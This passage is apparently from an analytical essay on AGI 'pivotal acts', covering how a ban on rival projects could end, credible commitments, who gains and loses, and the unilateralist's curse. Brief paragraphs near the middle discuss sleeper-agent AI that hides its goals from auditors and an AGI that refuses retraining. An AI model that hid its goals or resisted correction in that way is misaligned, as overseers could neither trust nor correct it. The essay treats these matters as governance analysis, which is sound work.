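The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the world could lift the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of solving its problems and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project that proceeds carefully. Governments could add their own conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

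These conditions are sensible, but they don't specify how many years of success would be enough or which experts would have to agree. Under the draft, the United States and China would decide together, so either could prolong the ban by refusing to change it. After a pivotal act, the actor would decide, unless it had given somebody else the authority.

Solving alignment would not be enough to make the ban safe to lift. The original argument for a pivotal act was that a careless project could destroy the world even if a careful one knew better, and this would still be true after the careful project solved alignment. The ban could safely end once careless projects could no longer cause a catastrophe. That might happen because safe methods had become so cheap and easy that even careless developers used them, or because other people's defences could contain an unaligned AI. If the defence were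 the actor's own AGI, the actor would still be enforcing the ban through it.

An actor could make the end of its ban on rival projects less arbitrary by announcing beforehand which tests would show that the ban could be lifted and which outsiders would run them. Without such a commitment, the ban would last until the actor felt safe, much as a curfew lasts until a general decides that order has returned.

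## Could the actor give up its power afterwards, and would anyone believe the promise?

The actor could answer worries about a lasting ban by promising to step down once the danger has passed. If people could rely on that promise, the actor's control would be temporary and would look more like emergency rule than a new world government. Some people who took power by force have kept such promises, but most of them depended on other people in ways that an actor with an AGI might not.

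### A promise that nobody can enforce

A promise to give up power after a pivotal act faces what political scientists call a commitment problem. This arises when someone would gain by making a promise that others believe, but would gain more by breaking it later, and the others can see this in advance. Before the act, the promise is easy to make because the actor has no power to give up yet, and it might dissuade frightened governments from attacking. After the act, keeping the promise would mean giving up real power, and no court, army or electorate could enforce it. Others also can't infer the actor's intentions from the promise, because an actor that meant to rule forever would make the same one.

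Even if the actor sincerely intends to give up its power, governments that doubt this will resist harder, so it will need more power to succeed, which makes its promise even harder to believe.

*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) gives a simple model of the choice facing a leader who has just carried out a successful coup. Keeping power is worth 1 to the leader, and trying to keep it and failing is worth 0, so trying is worth β on average, where β is the chance of success. Calling an election is worth t, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the leader likes the policies voters would choose. The leader stays if β is at least t, and otherwise calls an election. For example, a general who values the voters' choice at 0.7 should hold an election if his chance of keeping power without one is 60%, but stay if it is 80%.

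An AGI could push β close to 1. If the actor had a 99% chance of keeping power, it would step down only if it valued other people's decisions almost as highly as its own. The model leaves out conscience, and some people keep promises even when doing so hurts them badly. But outsiders can't see the actor's conscience, and different people may be in charge by the end of a long ban.

### Stepping down without ending the ban

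A general can return to the barracks and leave the country to run itself, but the actor in a pivotal act would find it harder to give up its power because the ban depends on that power. If it shuts down its AGI and sends its inspectors home while AGI is still dangerous, rival projects will start again, but if it keeps enough power to stop them, it hasn't stepped down.

The actor could give up its power early only if someone else took over enforcement. The new enforcer would have to be able to stop a determined government, so it would need much of the power that made the actor alarming. The handover could still be an improvement, especially if many governments controlled the new enforcer and could dismiss its officials. But each government would be subject to a force it could not resist alone.

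An actor that sincerely believes in the danger may also find it especially hard to give up power. Suppose it thinks the ban would have a 0.2% chance of failing each year under its control and a 1% chance under the best available successor. The ban's chance of lasting 50 years would then be about 90% under the actor and about 60% under the successor. If a failure could kill everyone, the actor would see that difference as an overwhelming reason to stay, whatever it had promised. These figures are invented, but people in power often think they do the job better than their successors would. The United States had a related worry in 1946, when it offered to give up its atomic weapons but wanted international controls in place first.

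### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had an office designed for temporary power. In an emergency, usually a war, a consul (one of the two chief magistrates) named a dictator on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked the other magistrates but could serve for at most six months, and people expected him to resign as soon as he had finished the job. The historian Livy, writing more than four centuries later, tells how Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. The story is partly legend.

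The limit seems to have held for about three centuries, probably because dictators depended on people who expected them to leave. Their soldiers were citizens with farms to go back to, and the other magistrates stayed in office. Livy says that in 363 BC the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to perform a religious ceremony, but he began raising troops for a war instead. The tribunes, who represented ordinary citizens, united against him and he resigned.

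By the first century BC, many soldiers relied on their own general for land and money. Sulla marched his army on Rome, and in 82 BC a law made him dictator with no fixed term. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, rewrote the laws, and gave up the office within about three years.

Sulla is probably the closest Roman parallel to an actor that seizes power, imposes its measures and leaves. But he could retire safely because he had killed many of his enemies and settled tens of thousands of loyal veterans on confiscated land. One of his measures took away most of the tribunes' powers, and the consuls of 70 BC restored them, eight years after his death. An actor that expected its ban to be reversed too would have a strong reason not to give up power.

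Julius Caesar did not follow Sulla's example of giving up the dictatorship. He was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, later for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. According to the biographer Suetonius, he said that Sulla didn't know his ABC when he laid down the dictatorship. Senators killed Caesar within weeks of the last appointment, but an actor guarded by AI might have no such threat to fear.

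### What coup leaders did next

The modern evidence is much better, and at first it looks encouraging. Goemans and Marinov recorded what happened after successful coups in 164 countries between 1960 and 2004. Their definition of a coup is broader than Powell and Thyne's because it includes rebels who take over the government. They counted an election as competitive if opposition candidates and more than one party could run and the leader's own office was at stake. Countries held such an election within five years after 25% of the 167 coups from 1960 to 1990, and after 74% of the 43 coups from 1991 to 2004.

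Those figures come from a draft. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), a blog post about a later version, gives the second figure as two-thirds. The published article, Marinov and Goemans's *Coups and Democracy* (2013), still found that most coups after 1991 led to competitive elections. According to the draft, the coup leader was out of power after the election in about three-quarters of the cases with data, both before and after the end of the Cold War.

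Marinov and Goemans attribute the change mostly to foreign money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments began to tie aid to elections. From 1991 to 2001, the chance of an election in any given year was about 12% in countries that hardly depended on aid and 30% in those that depended on it heavily. Before 1991, aid made no measurable difference. This contrast makes their explanation fairly persuasive, although 43 coups is a small number and a lot else changed around 1991.

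By the draft's statistical estimates, the odds of an election fell with each extra year after a coup, by about 12% a year before 1991 and about 6% a year afterwards. Part of this decline may be because the leaders most willing to hold elections did so early, leaving the less willing ones in power. Either way, the pattern is discouraging for a ban that might have to last for decades.

*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) explains why the pressure worked. Coup leaders who refused to hold elections lost their aid, and without it they couldn't pay their troops or keep the economy going. In Niger, General Salou Djibo held elections after his 2010 coup, but first he secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. (Soldiers took power there again in 2023.) An actor that had destroyed other countries' property and defied their governments would also want immunity before it stepped down.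 Granting it might be worthwhile, but then nobody could punish the actor for what it had done.

Thyne and Powell, in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, studied authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008 and found that coups made democracy more likely, particularly in the countries where it was otherwise least likely. They argue that coup leaders have reason to democratise quickly because they need legitimacy and economic growth. *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019) describes the result as a rough doubling of the chance of a transition to democracy when there had been a coup in the previous three years, though that chance remained low and bad outcomes remained much more likely.

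Thyne and Powell found nearly the same effect for failed coups, but Powell has since become more pessimistic about those. He and his co-authors found that six of the 13 transitions that followed failed coups had also followed a recent successful one. In several others, assassins, protesters or parliament had removed the dictator. Failed coups seemed mostly to help rulers continue in the direction they had already chosen, because the attempts exposed their opponents and provided an excuse to remove them.

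Successful coups have a mixed record of leading to democracy. *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2016) grants that elections now come sooner after coups, but disputes that coups promote democracy. Between 1990 and 2015, half of the successful coups against dictatorships produced a new dictatorship.

### The democratic coup

The law professor Ozan Varol has made the best-known case that soldiers who seize power sometimes give it up as promised. His *The Democratic Coup d'Etat* (2012) coined the term "democratic coup" for a coup in which the military overthrows an authoritarian regime in response to popular opposition and holds free elections soon afterwards. His main example is Portugal, where officers overthrew a dictatorship of nearly fifty years in 1974 and held elections within two years. Varol (2017), in *The Democratic Coup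 d'État*, adds Turkey, where democracy returned eighteen months after the 1960 coup.

Varol (2013), in *Egypt's Non-Democratic Coup d'Etat*, argues that a coup can be democratic only if voters have no real chance of removing the ruler. The Egyptian army's removal of President Mohamed Morsi in 2013 doesn't qualify, despite huge protests against him, because Egyptians had elected him a year earlier and might have voted him out.

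A pivotal act would not meet this condition everywhere, because it would override elected governments as well as dictatorships. A defender could reply that voters would not act in time to prevent extinction. But Varol had in mind rulers who refuse to leave office, and many democratic governments would still be letting voters decide about AI.

Varol also argues that the generals in a democratic coup act in their own interest, trying to write their preferences into the new constitution by controlling how people draft it, what it contains or which institutions it creates. The Portuguese officers secured a role for the military in the constitution of 1976 and kept it for six years. A departing actor would want to do roughly the same with the ban, and its preference might be a good one. But it would still leave behind a rule that later governments could not freely change, since the ban might not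 last otherwise.

### Emergency powers

Emergency powers are closer to what defenders have in mind, since a government takes them to deal with a particular danger and the law limits how it may use them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and classified 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government had no right to declare it, broke the constitution while it lasted or prolonged it beyond the legal limit. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and an unlawful emergency was more likely to follow political turmoil than a natural disaster.

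Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, studied how quickly countries restored their earlier rights and institutions after 850 emergencies. A fair share did so very quickly, but some took a long time and may never have done so in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. This is only a correlation, since countries with strong executives may differ in other ways, but it is a bad sign for an act that would give somebody more power than any constitution does.

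Good institutions and a real danger don't guarantee good behaviour either. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful states of emergency were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk.

Most governments in these studies kept to the law, but they normally had parliaments, judges and future voters to think about. The actor in a pivotal act would have declared its own emergency, and no court above it could rule that the emergency was over.

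### An actor that needs nobody

The evidence on coups applies to a pivotal act only to the extent that the actor still needs other people. Western donors could influence a junta because it had to pay its soldiers. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, and that a ruler could eventually replace the allies who helped him take power. An actor in that position would not need aid, taxes or a loyal army, so the pressure that worked on Niger's generals would not work on it.

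The actor would probably not become independent overnight, though. A company with one AGI and no factories of its own would still need electricity, spare parts, engineers and somewhere to put its machines. Just after the act, it might therefore be more like a junta in an aid-dependent country than an all-powerful ruler. Outsiders would have the most influence at that point, and they would lose it as AI took over the work. If they wanted the actor to accept limits, they would have to insist on them early, when they might also be most afraid of it.

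A democratic state would depend on taxpayers and voters for longer, and its leaders would leave office in the usual way, but its control over people in other countries would continue. A junta that holds an election gives power back to the people it has been ruling. An American president who lost an election would pass the enforcement regime on to another American president, and Kenyans would have no more say than before.

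### Devices that could make the promise believable

Since a promise alone offers little assurance, the actor could try to make it hard to break. The simplest way is to name a successor in advance, such as the coalition in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty or a new agency under the United Nations. Everyone could see whether the handover happened on the agreed day, and the successor's staff could count the chips and buildings that changed hands. But they could not be sure that the actor had kept no copy of its AGI, because model weights fit on ordinary storage.

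The successor might also be a front. After removing Morsi, the Egyptian army installed a civilian interim president, but he cited the army's takeover statement as the basis of his authority, and Varol concluded that the army still seemed to be the real source of power. An agency that relied on the actor's AI to find secret projects would similarly depend on the actor for its power. An agency with its own AGI would be independent of the actor, but people would then have to worry about what the agency might do with that AGI.

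The actor could divide control among several parties, each holding a separate key, so that no single successor could use the AGI alone. Yudkowsky similarly wanted both programmers and overseers to approve each task. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their strongest AI with several independent parties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers so that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Each key holder could test whether the AGI ran without its key, if its engineers could examine the machines. The scheme fails if the key holders conspire or if the company that designed the lock built in a way to bypass it.

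Disagreement could also paralyse the scheme. If the key holders must all agree to continue the ban, any one of them can end it, and if they must all agree to lift it, any one can prolong it forever. Suppose each of five key holders has a 5% chance of being unreasonable in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is unreasonable is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A majority vote would fail only if at least three were unreasonable in the same year, a chance of about 0.1%. But allies tend to be unreasonable at the same time, so the real risk of a majority failing would be higher, and a majority could also overrule a minority that was right.

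If the actor's power had an expiry date, everyone would know when it had passed. Expiry dates worked for the Romans while the dictator depended on others, but many emergency governments have stayed on past their legal limit. The actor would also have to choose the date without knowing how long alignment would take. If it promised ten years and researchers had not solved the problem after nine, it would ask for more time, and it might be right to. The promise would be more credible if outsiders had to approve each extension. Chips that need renewed licences could enforce this, although an actor with an AGI might learn to make its own replacements.

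The actor could instead train the AGI to refuse any order unrelated to the ban. Davidson and colleagues propose similar rules for AI in general, under which systems would refuse to help with a coup or to build secret loyalties into later models. Independent auditors could study the model, its training data and the code, and outside teams could try to trick it into misbehaving. These checks might reveal a hidden loyalty, but they could not prove that none existed. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them, and the auditors might be using much weaker AI than the project had.

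The owners could also retrain the AGI, or keep another version without the restriction. Davidson and colleagues want security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from accessing an unrestricted model. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but argue that some, such as government oversight, are outside the leader's control. Government oversight is less reassuring after a pivotal act, when the actor has already overridden governments. An AGI that refused all retraining would solve the retraining problem, but its operators could no longer correct its mistakes, and they chose a task AGI largely to keep that ability.

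Destroying the capability would be the most convincing way to give up power, if anyone could verify it. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, and international inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records. Inspectors could watch the actor crush its chips, but they could not confirm that it had deleted every copy of the AGI, and its staff would still know how to build another. The actor would also lose its means of enforcing the ban. Destruction would make most sense after a short ban in which the actor had made AGI safe for everyone, perhaps by having the uploaded researchers in Arbital's example solve alignment.

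### Commitments made in advance

Defenders of pivotal acts answer the commitment problem by proposing that the actor bind itself before the act with the clear public commitments that Habryka expected Yudkowsky to insist on. The actor might publish the exact activities it would forbid, name the body that would take over, and let that body's inspectors in before the AGI was finished.

The timing is the best part of this proposal. Before the act, the actor still needs its employees, investors and government, and any of them could withdraw support if it refused to be bound. A clear commitment would also help people act together afterwards. Governments that had all read the same list of forbidden activities would notice at the same moment if the actor began one, whereas with a vague promise each might wonder whether the others objected. Governments would still need some way to hurt the actor,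 so the commitment would be strongest early on, before AI had replaced the people the actor relied on.

But a detailed commitment also reveals the plan to everyone. If a company announced which governments it meant to override, and how, its own police would probably intervene first. Foreign governments might also attack the project before it was ready. Patell and Guest fear they would do so even if the United States only seemed close to having the ability. MIRI's trusted project was supposed to keep its research private, partly for such reasons. A powerful state could announce its plans more safely than a company, but doing so would also give its rivals time to prepare.

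Commitments might still help outsiders tell a modest actor from an ambitious one. Goemans points out that when donors insist on elections, coups become less attractive to plotters who want to rule against the voters' wishes, while plotters who broadly share the voters' views lose little. A condition could work the same way if an actor that only wanted the ban would lose little by accepting it and one that wanted more would lose a great deal. Letting several governments examine the AGI and hold some of the keys might be such a condition. But a modest actor might also refuse, because inspectors could steal or sabotage the model, so accepting the condition would reveal more about the actor's intentions than refusing it.

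## Who gains and who loses when the act freezes the balance of power?

Even if the actor kept every promise, the ban would help some people much more than others. A rule that nobody may build AGI applies equally to every country, but countries start from very different positions, and the rule makes it harder for weaker ones to catch up with or overtake stronger ones.

Who gains and who loses also depends on what the actor does with its own AGI. The actor could shut it down, leaving no one with AGI, or keep the only one in the world. If it kept the AGI, it could still share the benefits with everyone else.

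### If everybody stops

If the actor gives up its AGI too, the countries that are strongest today will probably stay strongest. Russia, for example, trails in AI but has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. If advanced AI might one day help an enemy find Russian missiles and submarines, a ban would protect Russia's main source of power while requiring it to give up little. The United States would keep its powerful armed forces but lose its lead in AI, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates at about seven months over China. China would lose its chance to overtake the United States.

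Countries that hoped to catch up through AI would probably lose more. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has too few people to raise a large army but enough money to buy many computers. A ban would close off one of the few ways a small country could become a major power.

Companies that already have strong models would also gain an advantage over newcomers. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. Nobody could legally train another that large without a special exemption, though that restriction would matter less where developers have published the weights of existing models.

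Countries that supply the chip industry would lose some of their bargaining power. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could together cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. Both would also have to approve any sale of the machines that make them, even to another member, so the Dutch company ASML would need Beijing's permission to supply a factory in Japan. Taiwan is in the most awkward position. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear technology, but China, which claims the island, would then help set the rules for Taiwan's most important industry. An act that destroyed the chip factories would be far worse for Taiwan.

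The companies building AGI would lose the profits they expected from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares four possible institutions for governing AI, points out that these companies pay their staff largely in shares. If they couldn't profit from frontier AI, the whole stock market might suffer, which would hurt even pension savers who never chose to invest in it. According to Scher and colleagues, the American government would have to compensate the owners of any chips it took for public use. If a foreign actor destroyed a company's chips, the company might have nowhere to claim compensation.

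Workers whose jobs AGI would have taken would gain from the ban, at least while it lasted. Many AI researchers would lose the careers they had trained for.

### If only the actor keeps AGI

An actor that keeps its AGI can go on getting stronger while everyone else stands still, so the balance of power is not frozen. Russia might go from one of the main winners to one of the main losers, since the actor's AGI might be able to defeat Russia's nuclear weapons. According to the 2025 comparison of institutions, rival states would worry that a project run by the United States alone threatened their security, their sovereignty or the survival of their governments. They might also fear that one American leader could secretly decide to strike first.

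The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the closest parallel, although its members chose to join. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their nuclear facilities. In return, the treaty gives them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

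India had taken part in the negotiations but refused to sign. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, so the cut-off date allowed China to have nuclear weapons and denied them to India. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), a top-secret note from an Indian official to the prime minister, lists the government's public objections: the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no meaningful link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy in countries without the bomb, and would require only those countries to accept inspections.

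India also wanted the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, for example for excavation. The United States offered to provide the explosions as a commercial service, so that India would not need its own devices. Indian officials called this "atomic apartheid", according to *NPT@50*, a study of the Indian archives by MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi. An actor that offered other countries the use of its AGI but forbade them to build their own would be proposing a very similar deal.

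Kumar (2020) concludes that India was pursuing its national interest while claiming to act on high principle. In a note that supports this conclusion, Haksar (1968), the prime minister's secretary, wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests. But self-interested objections can still be correct, and all four points on Husain's list described real inequalities in the treaty. Governments that objected to a pivotal act would probably be protecting their own interests too, and that alone wouldn't give the actor grounds to dismiss their complaints.

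The five nuclear powers have only partly kept their side of the bargain. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, mainly because of large American and Russian cuts. But none of the five has given up its weapons, and China is building more. The United States left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer observe the ban. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), arguing in part that the nuclear powers had shown no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament.

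The treaty's members meet to review it roughly every five years. According to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, and those of 2015 and 2022 also failed over regional disputes. Disarmament was therefore not the immediate cause of these failures, but Khotcholava (2026), writing for the United Nations' disarmament research institute six months later, found that members still disagreed about it, as well as about non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

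Even so, an unequal ban can benefit the countries it restricts. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either, which helps explain why nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban on AGI could protect a small country from a more powerful neighbour's AGI, even if a distant actor kept its own.

An actor's monopoly could be much worse for other countries than the one the five nuclear powers hold under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those powers can deter one another, and a country can reject their terms, as India did. It stayed outside the treaty, built its own weapons, and in 2008 still won permission from the main suppliers to buy civilian nuclear technology. After a pivotal act, no country could do what India did, because the act would have failed if one could. Other countries would also be less able to make the actor keep a promise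 to disarm than they are with the five nuclear powers.

### If the actor shares the benefits

An actor could keep its AGI and still give other people much of what they would have gained from having one, such as new medicines, cheap energy or a share of the income. Several proposed AI agreements already include this kind of sharing, though usually to persuade countries to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, suggests that sharing AI technology could attract countries that are not at the forefront. One scheme it describes would also require countries that meet international standards to penalize those that don't by restricting trade in AI products with them.

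*Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a coalition of countries, probably led by the United States. Its members would regulate AI at home, help stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share the benefits of AI among themselves. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Oxford researchers, combines similar limits on dangerous capabilities with redistributing the economic gains and helping poorer countries build their own expertise.

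Countries outside the draft treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips, which is a reason to join, but members would have no right to use others' models without the owners' permission. The draft promises less than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does on peaceful nuclear technology, although a treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence also has less to share.

What the actor shares affects how dependent other countries become on it. If it publishes the formula for a cancer drug, other countries can make the drug themselves, and the actor can't take the knowledge back. If it instead lets their hospitals consult its AGI, it can end the service whenever a government displeases it. The hospitals might gain more from the AGI than from any one drug, but their governments would then have another reason to obey the actor.

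An actor might also not want to share. The 2025 comparison of institutions lists having to share decisions, access and benefits among the disadvantages for the American government of bringing allies and companies into a project. The actor would have even less reason to share after the act, when it no longer needed partners.

### The cost of waiting

During a ban, people who are ill or old now might die of diseases that AGI would have cured. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for disease and ageing.

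In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have about 1,400, their life expectancy if everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would be 33% if success gave people only 60.

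Bostrom then allows for the possibility that waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r, starting from p. If the yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years for a starting risk of 50% and about eight months for 20%. At 5% it is best not to wait at all.

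In a more detailed version, safety improves fastest just after developers have an AGI to study, so the best time to pause is usually then, for a few months to a few years. This timing fits a pivotal act better than MIRI's campaign for a halt now, because the actor would already have its AGI when the ban began. But the result does not support a fifty-year ban, during which most of today's adults would die.

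Delay harms some people more than others. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. If the people who control the launch are never very old or very ill, they may keep putting it off. He thinks this danger is greater where a single dominant actor has broad discretion over the timing, as one would after a pivotal act.

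Poor people would gain from an early launch only if the new treatments reached them. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but very few Africans received them until the mid-2000s.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The analysis counts only the interests of people now alive. One objection, raised in a LessWrong discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, is that those people usually care about more than their own remaining years. Many parents would not accept a large risk to their children, or to humanity's survival, in order to live longer.

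Counting lives gives a different result from counting years. A ban that removed a 10% risk of extinction would save about 820 million lives on average, out of some 8.2 billion. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so the ban would have to last about 13 years before the deaths during it outnumbered the lives it saved. This comparison overstates the harm of waiting, because even a superintelligence could not prevent every death from its first day. It also ignores future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

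Delay does much less harm if the actor shares the benefits of its AGI, because the AGI could go on developing medicines during the ban. If everybody stopped, progress would depend on narrower systems. The draft treaty would let officials exempt medical AI from its training limits, so medical research would slow down but not stop.

### An unchecked race also picks winners

Defenders of a pivotal act can reply that not every country would have a fair chance without the ban either. Whoever builds AGI first may gain power over everyone else, and most people will have had no say in who that is. An Indian farmer has no more influence over a race between American and Chinese companies than over a pivotal act. If the race ends in extinction, no country will have a chance to catch up.

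Some work suggests that a moratorium could benefit even the countries in the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium becomes attractive to a state when the expected harm from losing control of a superintelligence outweighs the advantage of building one first. But a state that thinks the risk is small, or that it would win the race, will still expect to be worse off under a moratorium.

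The reply shows that unequal effects are not enough to condemn the act, since doing nothing has unequal effects too. But it doesn't excuse every way of carrying out the act. Nobody chooses how a race turns out, whereas an actor with the only AGI decides whether to shut it down, keep the gains or share them. If the actor could have shared new medicines safely and at little cost but kept them for its own citizens, the danger of a race would not justify letting people elsewhere die without treatment.

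## Who should judge that the act is needed?

Before carrying out a pivotal act, the actor would have to decide that the danger from rival projects justified all these costs. In the usual scenario it decides alone. This would be a poor way to decide even if every project able to act had good intentions, because the act would go ahead as soon as one project overestimated the act's value.

### The unilateralist's curse

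Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It affects any group whose members can each act in a way that affects everyone. In one of their examples, any of twenty advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and cools the whole world. In a real case, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

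This can happen even when, as in the model, every member of the group wants the common good and is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. A member who is too gloomy does nothing, but one who is too hopeful acts for everybody. Auctions have a similar problem, since the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that the act has a true value V, and that each project's estimate of it is V plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each project acts if its estimate is positive. If p is the chance that a single project mistakes a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of N projects acts is

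P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Now suppose five projects are each considering an act with a true value of −1, one standard deviation below zero. A project acts only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one project acts is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%, so the harmful act will probably happen even though each project is right 84% of the time. If the projects followed a majority vote instead, they would approve the act only about 3% of the time.

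Requiring all five to agree would often block an act that is needed. If the act's true value is +1, a majority approves it 97% of the time, but all five agree only 42% of the time, because one overly pessimistic estimate is enough to block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same curse in reverse, and mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution.

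Defenders of pivotal acts can object that these mistakes are not equally bad. If needed and harmful acts are equally likely, and the estimates are noisy evidence about which kind this one is, then letting any project act is better than a majority vote only if missing a needed act is at least about 18 times as bad as carrying out a harmful one. Someone who thinks that a missed act means extinction, and a harmful one means some years of needless restrictions, could easily accept that ratio. But the project that acts might also be wrong about its own AGI. If it launched an unaligned AGI believing it was safe, the harmful act could cause extinction too, and the two mistakes would be about equally bad.

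### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under it, someone who is acting for the common good and knows that others could take the same action should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. They describe several ways to apply the principle.

The most obvious remedy is for the projects to talk. If the five in the example shared their estimates and acted on the average, the standard deviation of the error would shrink to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the harmful act would go ahead only about 1% of the time. In practice, they might not want to share, because a project that revealed what its AGI could do might help its rivals build one. Some projects might also be secret, and people who have heard all the same facts often still disagree.

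A project that can't talk to the others can require a higher estimate of the act's value before it acts. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably have a low opinion of the act. In one version of the model, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of one, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, considers a group of scientists who are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper. One who thinks publication would do good might still stay silent, reasoning that if nobody else would publish, they must all think it a bad idea. But the others can reason in the same way, and then their silence is no evidence of what they think. The post's solution is for each scientist who thinks publication would do good to publish only some of the time. With 15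 scientists who are each right 75% of the time, the probability should be about 15%.

By the post's formula, this group publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all of them act on their own impressions. It fails to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. With a majority vote, the group would make either mistake less than 2% of the time. So careful reasoning by each member helps, but much less than deciding together. It's also hard to imagine an AGI company deciding by lottery whether to override the world's governments.

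Members of the group can also defer to a rule about who decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people may keep their own opinions if they don't act on them. Even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias, because only one person's errors would count. A better rule is to follow existing laws or hold a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines the next year. National law is less useful when any of several countries could act, since the country with the most favourable view of the act is most likely to allow it.

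A vote also needs an electorate. The simplest choice is everyone who could carry out the act, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this leaves out people who could have gained that ability and decided it was a bad idea. This seems a serious problem with AGI, because a company that gave up building it as too dangerous would have no vote, while each company that continued would have one. The voters would all be people who had accepted a risk that others refused. A vote among everyone affected would avoid this and do much better on consent, but it would be far harder to organise, especially in secret.

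Some people think that conformity does more harm than the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives examples of people who did good by defying their peers, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and his co-authors had already conceded that applying their principle throughout history might have done more harm than good. They suggest that a bias towards acting alone may have partly corrected for other pressures to conform, which used to be very strong. This is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but most of the people in the paper's examples could not have endangered everyone by being wrong.

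### When the projects make the same mistakes

The example assumed that the projects' errors are independent, but real AGI projects hire from the same small pool of researchers, who read much of the same work. The projects may also ask similar AI systems for advice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on the same 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)).

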